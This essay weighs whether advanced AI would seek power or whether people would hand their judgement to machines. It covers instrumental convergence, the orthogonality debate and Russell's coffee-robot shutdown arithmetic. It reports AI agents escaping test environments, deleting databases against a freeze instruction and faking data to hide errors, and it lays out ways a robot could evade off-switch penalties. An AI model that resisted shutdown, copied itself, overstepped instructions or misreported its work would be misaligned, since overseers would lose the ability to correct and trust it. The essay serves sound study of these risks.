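# Would advanced AI seek power, or is the danger that people hand their judgement to machines?

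## The two claims and what each would have to show

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, do research and act on the internet with little supervision, and people who study them disagree about how this could go badly wrong. One long-running dispute is about whether AI would seek power. Some, such as the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), argue that an AI wouldn't want to take over the world. Others, including Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, reply that a very capable system would take control anyway, as a step in some task that people gave it. Ma covers Hinton's interview on this in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026). A third group worries that users may surrender their judgement one decision at a time because the machine's answers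 keep looking better, as Hochman argues in *AI may not take over the world* (2026).

Specialists divide in much the same way. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, while 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. The percentages are rough, because only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied and the survey predates the incidents of 2026. Respondents who expected AIs to remain tools also tended to think that people can always switch them off and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated, though none of these beliefs implies the others.

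In its popular form the sceptical argument makes two claims, one about machines (they have no ambition, so they will not take over) and one about people (the realistic danger is that we grow helpless). The first of these already contains an inference, so it is easier to test the argument as three claims:

(A) AI systems lack intrinsic ambition: they do not want power or dominance for its own sake.

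(B) They therefore pose no threat of takeover.

(C) Deskilling and dependence, meaning that people lose abilities and can no longer do without the machines, are the more realistic route to harm.

A needs evidence about how developers build and train these systems. B needs a reason to think that a system without ambition would have no other cause to take control, or would fail if it tried. C ranks deskilling against another danger, so it needs an estimate of that danger as well as evidence about human behaviour. Its defenders often leave out the estimate.

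### The terms

Much of the disagreement depends on what "agent", "final goal" and "instrumental goal" mean. An agent is a system that chooses actions over time to bring about some result. The caretaker of a block of flats is an agent, since he will ring a second plumber if the first does not turn up. A final goal is something an agent aims at for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it aims at because it helps with another goal. If the caretaker wants the tenants to be comfortable simply because he likes them, their comfort is a final goal. Getting the boiler serviced is an instrumental goal, because it helps keep them comfortable.

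Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. A caretaker gains a little power from the key to one flat and much more from a master key. Power-seeking is acting to gain or keep power, whatever the motive. A caretaker who asks for the master key so that he can reach burst pipes quickly is seeking power, and so is one who asks because he enjoys being able to walk in anywhere. Only the second has intrinsic ambition, which means wanting power for its own sake.

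Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want it to pursue. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory case in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. An agent doesn't need wishes to behave this way. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper from the research organisation LawZero, accordingly defines misalignment by its effects, as outputs that systematically steer decisions towards outcomes that developers and users did not intend.

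In a takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity by their own action and against human wishes. People can also lose control by handing decisions to AI systems and no longer checking them, until they find they cannot manage on their own, even though nothing took control from them. Public discussion often blurs the two. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, the robotics entrepreneur Jay Chooi warns that AI could "take over the world" simply by carrying on with its assigned job of automating everything. He uses the language of takeover to describe people giving up control. The usual technical term, loss of control, doesn't separate the two either. Bengio and colleagues apply it to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control", without specifying how control was lost. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research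 Priorities* has a very similar definition and includes systemic loss-of-control risks among the subjects of recent research.

### Where a model's dispositions come from

Developers train a model rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. The model is a large network of adjustable connections, and training sets their strengths in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to imitate a vast amount of human writing, along with images and video. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks many times, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make rewarded behaviour more likely and unrewarded behaviour less likely. Bengio's September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, explains that developers reward correct answers to checkable problems, success at tasks in the outside world, and conduct approved by human raters or by AI systems standing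 in for them. Both stages can leave tendencies that nobody specified. The people who wrote the imitated text were pursuing goals, and the patterns in their writing carry those goals into the model. Rewarding approval can favour flattery over truth. The rewards stop when training ends, but the system keeps behaving as if they were still coming. Bengio uses "seek" and "try" as shorthand for this mechanism, as one might say that a plant seeks sunlight, and makes no claim about consciousness.

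A trained model by itself turns an input into an output. To make it an agent, developers add software called scaffolding, which connects the model to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer, and runs it in a loop. The model makes a plan, takes a step, receives the result as new input and revises the plan. Usually a person states the goal in ordinary language. Whether a model counts as an agent therefore depends partly on how people use it. The same model can answer a single question in a chat window or, with scaffolding, spend hours on a project.

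These agents have become much more capable within a year. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops before December 2025, found that they could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person half an hour. They now often finish tasks that would take a person a day or more. In the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI system solved or made progress on nearly 400 of some 4,000 open mathematics problems. It did so within days, according to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*. OpenAI's models also exploited an unknown software flaw during an experiment, got out of the test environment and reached the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. So when Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, they were assessing an earlier generation.

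### From no ambition to no takeover

Suppose that A is true and no AI system wants power for its own sake. B still does not follow, because A rules out only one motive for seeking power. The caretaker with the burst pipes had no love of control, but he had a reason to want the master key. Instrumental convergence generalises this point. It is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share certain instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. Hinton gives the example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent one might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. A really smart one would see that this was not what people meant, but Hinton thinks even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from us "because that's the way to get stuff done". Even if he is wrong about this, B does not follow from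 A.

B therefore needs another premise, and its defenders offer two different ones. The first, from the philosopher Maarten Boudry in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, is about design. A chess program about to deliver checkmate does not resist being unplugged, because its goal is limited to the game. Boudry argues that developers can limit the goals of more advanced systems in the same way. Such a system would pursue its goal only while running and always subject to further instructions, and any resistance to shutdown would cancel its reward. A system that had such goals would have little reason to cling to power. But Boudry is describing how developers ought to build AI. B also requires that they all do so, and that training reliably produces the goal they intended, which it failed to do in the case of the coin.

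The other premise concerns ability. A system might have reason to seize control but be unable to. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* points to the electricity, cooling, specialised chips and networks on which AI depends, all of which people can interrupt. LeCun's comments on the recent break-ins by AI agents also bear on ability. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, that the test environments were leaky, and that such incidents are "totally preventable". He may well be right, but this doesn't show whether AI would seek power. Good containment would protect people whether or not a system wanted power, and if containment failed, a system with no desire for power could still have some other reason to act.

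A is disputed. Russell says in Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* that since about 2020 the field has in effect been producing "imitation humans". The people who wrote the training text want to stay alive, get rich and gain power, and Russell thinks systems that imitate them will probably end up with the same objectives. This prediction is based on how the systems are trained, and a system that imitates how ambitious people write may not share their ambitions. If Russell is right, the popular argument fails at its first step. Its conclusion could still be true, because an ambitious system that is too weak to act on its ambition is not a threat.

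### What "more realistic" could mean

C does not depend on A in either direction. Hochman imagines an AI called Solomon, which is not conscious, does not fear being switched off and has "no desire for domination". City officials ask it to cut congestion, and it does. Asked to reduce road deaths to zero, it proposes a ban on driving. Asked to stop terrorism, it wants everybody's messages, locations and purchases, and explains that without them its plan would be 40% less effective. Each time the people in charge click "Accept". One could rewrite the story with a Solomon that craved power, and the officials might behave no differently. What C says about skill and dependence stands or falls with human conduct. (Solomon's worst proposals have a second cause, it should be said: the officials ask for an absolute result and never state what they would refuse to give up for it. That is closer to misalignment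 than to lost skill.)

The difficulty with C is the word "realistic", which writers use in at least three senses. The Live Science article says takeover is not the "most likely" danger, which is a statement about probability. The Indian Express column *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* calls the surrender of judgement the "more immediate" danger, which is a statement about timing. The same column grants that an AI could harm people without wanting to. Zador and LeCun combined probability and timing when they wrote of "far more likely risks" in "the near future".

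The remaining meaning is that the danger is better evidenced, and here C has an advantage. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that relying on AI tools weakens critical thinking and encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice over one's own knowledge or other evidence. For risks that depend on future capabilities, they say, the evidence comes from modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. But a harm that builds up from many small events will nearly always be better documented than one that could happen only once. A motorist has far more evidence about parking fines than about fatal crashes, and will probably get a fine first, but it would be odd to call seat belts a distraction for that reason.

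### Three sizes of harm

The comparison with parking fines also brings in severity, and the debate fails to separate harms of very different size. The smallest are local errors. The Straits Times' *AI pioneer calls for digital trails and clearer accountability for AI agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that deleted the software firm PocketOS's entire production database and back-ups, and an assistant from the company Replit that wiped a company's database despite an instruction to freeze all changes, then generated fake data that covered up errors. Such failures can be expensive, but the victims can usually find out what happened and rebuild, and everyone else carries on.

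A lasting loss of human ability is larger and harder to notice. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face, told CBS News that people who stop practising a skill lose it, and that when something then goes wrong there is "no human you can point to who can fix it". In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Dennett feared "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence", a concern that belongs mainly at this level. People would still have the formal authority to change course, and they could in principle relearn what they had forgotten, though it might take years.

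Permanent loss of human control is the largest of the three, because it removes the chance to correct the mistake. Either a successful AI takeover or gradual disempowerment could cause it. In gradual disempowerment, humans slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation, which could happen without any AI seeking power.

Arguments on both sides often switch between moderate and extreme harms. C looks very strong if "harm" means that doctors or programmers become worse at their work, while the rival danger has to amount to the end of human control. This compares a moderate harm with the greatest one, and the moderate harm will usually seem more realistic. Someone who claims that deskilling is more likely than power-seeking AI to lead to permanent loss of control has to show much more, including why people would not notice the decline and reverse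 it. Someone who argues that AI would take over has a similar burden. An agent deleting a database is good evidence that agents can exceed their instructions, but rather poor evidence that a system could gain control of a society and keep it while people were trying to take it back.

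## Whether a mind that did not evolve would want to dominate

The usual defence of claim A, that AI systems have no intrinsic ambition, starts from where human ambition came from. Zador and LeCun set it out in Scientific American. Intelligence, they write, is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, and it no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. Among our primate ancestors cleverness helped an animal to win rank, and rank helped it to leave offspring. The two therefore go together in us, and we wrongly expect to find them together in anything intelligent. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

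1. The wish to dominate comes from natural selection, which favoured it in animals that compete for rank and mates.
2. Natural selection did not make AI.
3. Intelligence and the wish to dominate come apart even among animals and people.
4. Machines will therefore want power only if we build the wish into them, and we have no reason to.

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has made the same argument for over a decade. Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, quotes his 2015 complaint that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Pinker suggested that AI might just as well develop "along female lines", good at solving problems and with no desire to dominate anyone. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, adapted from his 2018 book, he compares the fear of a takeover to worrying that jet planes,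 because they fly better than eagles, will some day swoop down and seize our cattle.

LeCun has kept to the argument with small changes. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reports that in 2023 he predicted AI would surpass people in every domain but still take its goals from them, since "we will design AI to be like the supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member". At a conference near Delhi in February 2026, he said that "machines will only desire domination if we hardwire it into them" and added that of course we won't, according to ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026).

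### Elephants, orangutans and clever staff

Zador and LeCun offer two clever animals as evidence. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, and female orangutans do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun admit that the males of both species fight, but they attribute this more to testosterone than to intelligence. The comparison is enough to show that intelligence alone doesn't produce a drive to dominate. Male elephants are presumably no cleverer than females, so something else must make them fight for rank. LeCun's 2023 post added the reverse case of wolves and baboons, which have the drive but are far less intelligent than people.

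The same animals are poor evidence about what does produce the drive to dominate. LeCun wrote in his post that orangutans lack it because they are not social, and in 2026 he again said that humans want to dominate because we are social animals who crave prestige. Yet by his own earlier account, male orangutans, which live mostly alone, fight over females, and female elephants, which are very social, have no clear hierarchy. Both cases count against the social explanation. The males that fight gain something by winning. Only the strongest male elephants mate, for example. If dominance appears where it brings a benefit, the biology is less reassuring than it looked, because a machine might also benefit from control, though not by having offspring.

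The evidence from humans is weaker. Zador and LeCun say that people who seek positions of power are rarely the smartest, but they cite no evidence. Even if that is true, it compares people with one another, and people are fairly close in ability. The cleverest employee of a company can't outwit the board, the lawyers and the police at once, so we learn little from his good behaviour about a system that could.

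This also weakens LeCun's comparison of AI with staff. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun says that AI will work like a team of diligent research assistants, and that even if the assistants are better at research than we are, "we will still be their boss". That describes well how people would like AI to behave. But a human assistant already has affection for colleagues, a fear of prison and a wish to go home at the end of the day, and the designers of an artificial assistant have to supply something that has the same effect. LeCun himself mentions one difference, that a doctoral supervisor eventually wants the student to become autonomous.

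### What the orthogonality thesis gives each side

Pinker writes in Popular Science that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." This is close to what philosophers, following Nick Bostrom, call the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, as if intelligence and final goals were the two axes of a graph and nearly every point on it were a possible mind. Bostrom is among the best-known writers to warn about superintelligent AI, so sceptics such as Pinker share this premise with their opponents.

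They share the thesis because it supports both sides. If intelligence fixes no final goal, we can't presume that a very intelligent machine would be ambitious, kind or obedient, or that it would take any interest in us. Pinker's example of a harmless mind is the shmoo, a cartoon creature that happily barbecues itself for people to eat. Such a mind is possible, and so is a clever machine that cares only about the length of a queue. The thesis covers only what is possible. To learn which of these minds developers are likely to get, we have to look at how they make them.

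Pinker says that goals are extraneous to intelligence, but he does not apply this consistently. He makes fun of stories in which an AI, told to maintain the water level behind a dam, floods a town. He argues that a machine that clever would understand what people meant, because interpreting a speaker's intentions is part of intelligence. That is true, but acting on those intentions also requires a goal. A con artist, for example, understands what his victim wants but does not try to provide it. Pinker is more convincing when he says that people able to build such a machine would hardly put it in charge without testing it, though safety then depends on how good the tests are.

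### Motives that nobody wrote

*Instrumental succession*, a paper from August 2026, argues that much speculation about AI wrongly assumes that it will behave like an organism, because natural selection gave animals with brains intermediate goals that serve reproduction, whereas AI was engineered. Those who doubt that AI would seek power are right about that history, but they would be wrong to infer from it that AI could not have acquired any evolved traits.

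Language models, which power today's chatbots and agents, imitate people, who did evolve. In an interview with the World Economic Forum, Bengio says that we want to survive because evolution made us this way, and that it is "kind of surprising" to start seeing the same in AI systems. He suggests pretraining as one possible reason. If he is right, natural selection would have shaped these systems indirectly, through the people they imitate.

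It is hard to say how much ambition a model picks up from human writing. A model that can write a convincing Macbeth can also write monks and contented gardeners, and later training favours some of these voices over others. But the difference between playing a part and having a lasting motive shrinks once the model works as an agent, because it acts on what it writes, and a part it plays for long enough has the same effects as a motive. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that tales of AI developing a will to survive reveal more about us than about language models. That is a fair warning against reading motives into text, but a machine may have picked up some ambition even if people are too quick to see it.

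Developers do not write a model's motives by hand, so the promise not to build in ambition is weaker than it sounds. According to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, Bengio goes further and holds that current training inevitably produces hidden goals that current methods cannot reliably patch. Nobody has proved that this is inevitable, but good intentions don't answer his argument. The sceptics need a method that keeps unwanted motives out or finds them afterwards, and they need the companies to use it competently. LeCun told Forlini that many AI labs lack even a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If they can't build a secure test environment, there is little reason to be sure that they will get the motives right.

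### Breeding and running wild

Pinker has called the creation of AI "intelligent design", in contrast to the competitive process that produced humans. The blog post *Pinker on machine intelligence safety* (2016) quotes him and objects that he ignores cultural evolution. Technologies vary too, and people copy some versions and abandon others.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection will shape AIs too. Selection needs variation, some way for traits to persist from one generation to the next, and differences in how well the variants spread. Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, expects the market for AI agents to provide all three. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its own agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options, so it will generally do better, and other companies will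 copy it. As months go by without a serious mistake, managers drop the checks to save money. Ruthless agents spread even though nobody wants them, because each company is trying to keep up with its competitors. Hendrycks presents the story as speculative, and he may underrate the customers and courts that punish a company whose software breaks the law.

Even if he is right, it does not quite follow that machines would crave power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. One of its examples is an AI that helps people develop more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. Such an AI could be selfish in this sense without wanting anything. Competition might therefore produce machines that gain influence, but this would neither support nor refute claim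 A.

Training, like evolution, is a kind of selection, since it strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, but it need not favour the same traits. Rabbits fear foxes because those that didn't tended to be eaten before they could breed. A model in training gets no reward simply for staying switched on. It would learn to avoid shutdown only if shutdown tended to reduce its rewards, and developers who anticipate this can design the rewards differently.

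Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply to Hendrycks that selection comes in degrees. The more intelligent planners direct it, the less it resembles the blind process that made animals selfish, and they think AI development is more like the domestication of animals. Boudry makes the argument for a general audience in Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*. Most dogs are gentle because people kept aggressive ones from breeding. An animal is domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and by that test AI is still domesticated, since people decide which models to develop and release. Customers mostly want friendly and accurate systems, and companies hurry to fix a chatbot that misbehaves.

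Boudry acknowledges the limits of this comparison. Some breeders wanted aggressive dogs and got them. Even gentle dogs sometimes bite, and cattle still struggle at slaughter, because thousands of years of breeding have not erased the instincts of their wild ancestors. An AI has no wild ancestors, which should make it easier to tame. But pretraining on human writing may give it something like inherited instincts, in which case developers, like breeders, are working with something they did not design from scratch.

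The dispute moved to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, when the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned about AI that can evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose the criteria for selection and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens without human control (Quillette, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, 2026). Boudry agrees that an ecosystem of self-copying AIs would be dangerous but thinks it is further off than they do. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer that breeding can go wrong too, because breeders have to judge complex AI by its behaviour, and such tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without permission, though they grant that this did not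 come about through evolution. Their appeal to the shared "intuition" of experts is less convincing.

For now, Boudry's comparison of AI development to domestic breeding is the better description, because companies still choose what to train and what to sell. Whether it stays accurate depends on who makes those choices. Wiblin (2026), introducing an interview with Bengio, notes that the leading companies are trying to get current models to design their successors as soon as possible, which Bengio thinks is absurd. Companies that do this would give up part of the control that makes AI development resemble breeding.

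### Should an AI have goals at all?

In February 2026, LeCun wrote a post disagreeing with remarks Bengio had made at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. The blog page *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces the post. By LeCun's account, Bengio said that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, like an idealised scientist, because goals could give them dangerous drives. LeCun replied, "I don't think any system can do anything useful without an objective."

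*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) had already explained how such a predictor might work. It compares the predictor to the laws of physics, which give predictions without a preference for any outcome. An ordinary language model learns what people would say, including their lies and their pleading. Bengio would rewrite the training data so that verified facts appear in one form and things that people merely claimed appear in another. One could then ask a question in the form reserved for facts and get the model's prediction of what is true, rather than of what a person would say. If this works, training would no longer teach the model to imitate people. From a letter in which a man begs for his life, for example, it would learn something about the man without learning to plead as he does.

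LeCun recommends the reverse, that AI systems have goals and safety limits and be built so that they can only pursue the goals within the limits. The system he described to Manyika contains a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from the present state and a possible action. A person specifies the state they want, and the system searches for a sequence of actions that leads to it. The limits would rule out some of those sequences in advance.

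LeCun and Bengio disagree partly over the word "objective". A program that forecasts the weather has the training objective of making its errors small, and farmers find it useful even though it has no preference about whether it rains. But LeCun is right that a system that acts needs some standard for choosing between actions. Bengio does not really deny this. Fortune (2026) reports that he sees the honest predictor as a foundation for more capable systems and as an independent check on AI agents, and according to Wiblin, by April he believed that it could be turned into an agent without losing its safety guarantees. Both men therefore expect useful agents with goals, but Bengio would build them on an honest predictor, while LeCun would constrain them with hard limits.

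Neither Bengio nor LeCun has shown that his design works at scale. Wiblin reports that critics doubt Bengio's guarantees would be so solid in practice and fear his system would arrive too late to matter. LeCun's plan relies almost entirely on the limits placed on the machine. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he expects careful engineering and regulation to make AI safe, as they did aircraft. But aircraft engineers know what failure they are trying to prevent, while LeCun's designers would have to foresee harmful ways of meeting a goal in order to rule them out. Hochman's Solomon, asked to end road deaths, proposed a ban on driving, and a machine that can do nothing except fulfil its goal would do the same unless somebody had thought to forbid it.

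They agree on the point in the exchange that matters most for claim A. LeCun wrote that language models are "intrinsically unsafe" because they have no objectives and "merely emulate the humans" who wrote their training text. His remark about hardwiring, made the same month, answered a question about a future superintelligence that would not be a language model. Together, the two statements are reassuring about machines that nobody has built yet, but not about current language models, which keep whatever traits they picked up from human writing.

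### How far the argument gets

The argument from evolution establishes part of claim A. Intelligence alone is no reason to expect ambition, so anyone who predicts an ambitious machine has to explain where the ambition would come from. In language models, it might come from imitating people or from competition between products. Both explanations are plausible, but neither proves that any existing system wants power for its own sake. Claim A is a reasonable starting assumption about a machine whose goals people actually designed, but whether it holds for today's models is an open question.

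Even the sceptics do not base claim B, that AI poses no threat of takeover, only on AI's lack of ambition. Pinker adds that without human cooperation a power-hungry AI would be "an impotent brain in a vat". *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity. These claims about ability can go out of date. Pinker was writing in 2018 about programs that could do little beyond the task they were set up for. LeCun said in Seoul that AI mostly replays what people already know, but he made an exception for mathematics and software.

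Even if an AI had no ambition, that would not settle B. Boudry's article mentions what Russell calls the gorilla problem, which is that gorillas are far stronger than we are but live at our mercy. Male gorillas fight hard for rank, but this has not protected them from us. Most of the people who cut down their forests did so for timber or farmland, without any desire to rule over gorillas.

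## Power as a means to almost any goal

The main reply to the no-ambition argument is that most of the jobs people give AI systems will go better with more time, money and computers, and without interruptions. A system that is good at finding means to ends will therefore often have a reason to acquire these things, even if it has no intrinsic ambition. The reply doesn't depend on a theory of where machine ambition might come from, so LeCun's elephants and orangutans don't count against it.

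### The chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) considered what a very capable robot would do if its only goal were the harmless-sounding one of playing chess. He concluded that it would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal. He called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

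Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalls audience members standing up, red in the face, to shout objections to his argument. Others told him that he was treating machines as people, or that his reasoning held only for things that had evolved. The reasoning doesn't depend on evolution, and Omohundro thinks it applies to anything that is trying to accomplish something, including committees, companies and bacteria. He admits that it fails for a few "perverse" goals, such as turning yourself off.

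Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named instrumental convergence and gave it its usual form. He argues that some things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that this conclusion follows. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that most adults file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. They file because not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

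Survival is the best-known of the proposed shared goals. A robot built to play chess can't play if it is unplugged, so being unplugged is very bad by the standard of its goal. Bostrom extends this reasoning to any final goal that concerns the future, since an agent that still exists can usually help achieve it. Software that can copy itself has less reason to survive, because a copy with the same goal would keep pursuing it. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, still expects each copy to protect itself, because it would be more certain of its own commitment to chess than of the others'.

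Keeping one's goals may be even more basic. If a programmer edits the robot so that it also cares about draughts, it will play less chess. The edit is a loss by the robot's current goal, so the robot has a reason to prevent it. Both authors list exceptions. An agent might adopt a new goal to make a promise or threat believable, or drop part of a goal that takes up too much memory. People also change their goals. Bostrom mentions someone who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake.

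An agent also has a reason to improve itself. Developing a better chess algorithm takes resources once but improves play in every later game. Bostrom is more guarded about this than Omohundro, because intelligence takes resources to maintain and an agent with good advisers may not need more of its own. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims about until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself permanently, then digests part of its brain because it has less need for it.

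Omohundro also thinks that self-improving systems would remove their own inconsistencies until they behaved like the perfectly rational agents of economic theory. In Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, he describes a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, wasting fuel. But an inconsistency does harm only if a situation exposes it. Bostrom makes this point about inconsistent probabilities, which do little harm to an agent that never meets a clever bookmaker. So it would be unwise to assume that every capable system will become a perfect maximiser.

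Resources are the last of these means, along with better technology, which gets more out of the same resources. The chess robot would benefit from faster computers and from money for chess books and tutors. It might break into other machines or rob a bank to get them, because nothing in its goal counts against doing so. Even a modest goal can lead an AI to keep seeking resources. Bostrom's example is an AI whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be quite certain that it counted correctly, so it checks, builds more equipment and checks again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if checking uses up nothing the AI cares about, it never has a reason to stop.

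That condition matters because checking usually takes some effort. Bostrom grants that agents that can't get resources easily, or that compete with others of similar ability, may not find it worthwhile to gather more. His most dramatic conclusions, about machines that colonise the universe, concern a superintelligence without rivals.

Neither author thinks disaster is certain. Omohundro recommends building machines with cooperative goals and surrounding them with laws and enforcement, and he has seen no evidence that suitable goals are extremely hard to design. But he worries that simple fixes tend to bring back the same behaviour in a more complicated form.

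### The price of coffee

Stuart Russell illustrates the argument with a robot that fetches coffee. In Scientific American, he describes self-preservation as a logical consequence of having any purpose at all, because the robot can't achieve its purpose if it is dead.

Suppose the robot scores 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it doesn't. There is a probability of 0.1 that a person will switch it off on the way. The robot can prevent that, for instance by disabling its switch, at a cost of *c*, measured on the same scale as the coffee. If it leaves the switch alone, it expects

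0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

If the robot disables the switch, it is sure to deliver the coffee, and the expected value is 1 − *c*. Disabling the switch is better when this is more than 0.9, so *c* must be below 0.1. If *c* is 0.02, for example, the expected value is 0.98 and the robot disables the switch. If *c* is 0.3, the expected value is only 0.7 and the robot leaves the switch alone. The calculation doesn't include any fear of death or liking for control.

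More generally, if the task is worth *V* and the chance of a switch-off is *p*, the robot prevents it whenever *c* is less than *p* × *V*. A penalty that is large enough for one task may therefore be too small for another. With *c* at 0.5, the coffee robot doesn't prevent the switch-off. If the same robot gets a task worth 100, it will prevent the switch-off whenever the penalty is below 10, so 0.5 no longer deters it.

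The calculation also depends on the robot's ability. Suppose half its attempts to disable the switch fail, and whenever one fails somebody notices and turns it off at once. Trying gives it at best 0.5, compared with 0.9 for not trying, so it leaves the switch alone even if *c* is zero. If its skill improves until only one attempt in fifty fails, trying gives it 0.98 − *c*, so it tries to disable the switch whenever *c* is below 0.08, even though its goal hasn't changed. Bostrom similarly warns that an agent that cooperates only because this serves its goal would turn on people as soon as it expected to do better without them.

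### The argument on Facebook

In September 2019 LeCun posted on Facebook an article he had written with Zador, and several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments. The page *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell gave the starkest version of the coffee robot example. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Pressing the button does not make the robot any worse at its task, so the best plan always includes pressing it. Russell said that nobody could answer this point, because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

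LeCun had five answers:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has nothing left to protect, and anyone can turn it off.
- Only "unbelievably stupid" designers would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
- Competent designers would also include a way to add new safeguards when the machine behaved badly in a way they had not foreseen.
- Even a very intelligent machine is open to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person.
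- A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win.

The first answer is correct about a single cup of coffee, because *p* × *V* is zero after delivery. It helps less with a job that never ends, such as keeping an office supplied with coffee. The physical weakness of machines and the second machine both make resistance less likely to succeed, as with the clumsy robot. The safeguards raise *c*. If the robot loses 1,000 points for disabling the switch, it will never do so to deliver a coffee. LeCun compared Russell's argument to saying that cars without brakes would cause fatal accidents, which is true, but people put brakes in cars.

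Zador questioned whether switching off the human was the best solution. He argued that a robot that attacks people risks retaliation, and that a robot powerful enough not to care could put a force field around its off switch instead. Killing people, he wrote, solves the problem just as 642 and −638 solve *X* + *Y* = 4. Russell replied that pressing the button was the best solution in the problem as he had defined it, and that he also wanted to avoid a robot that nobody could ever switch off. Zador had a good point that murder is rarely the easiest way to achieve a goal. But he conceded the main issue with his force field example, because a robot that puts its off switch out of reach gains power over the people who might have used it.

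LeCun also argued that instrumental goals affect behaviour much less than built-in ones, citing the orangutan's lack of interest in dominance as evidence. The arithmetic partly supports him. The coffee robot will never give up more than 0.1 to keep running, whereas a robot that valued survival for its own sake might give up any amount. But even a weak reason can determine what a robot does if it has no reason to do otherwise.

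On safeguards, Russell thought there was "no hope" of working out the right objective in advance and putting it into the machine. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there were too many caveats to add each one explicitly. The coffee robot shows why this is hard. The cost *c* depends on how the robot stays switched on, and the robot will choose the method with the lowest *c*. Its designers might set a penalty of 1,000 for disabling the switch and another for hurting anybody. The robot could then lock the kitchen door, leave a copy of itself on the office computer or tell the person with the switch that the coffee is for his boss. Unless somebody has thought to penalise these too, *c* may be only 0.01 for each. So the designers have to foresee every case or define interference broadly enough to cover the ones they miss.

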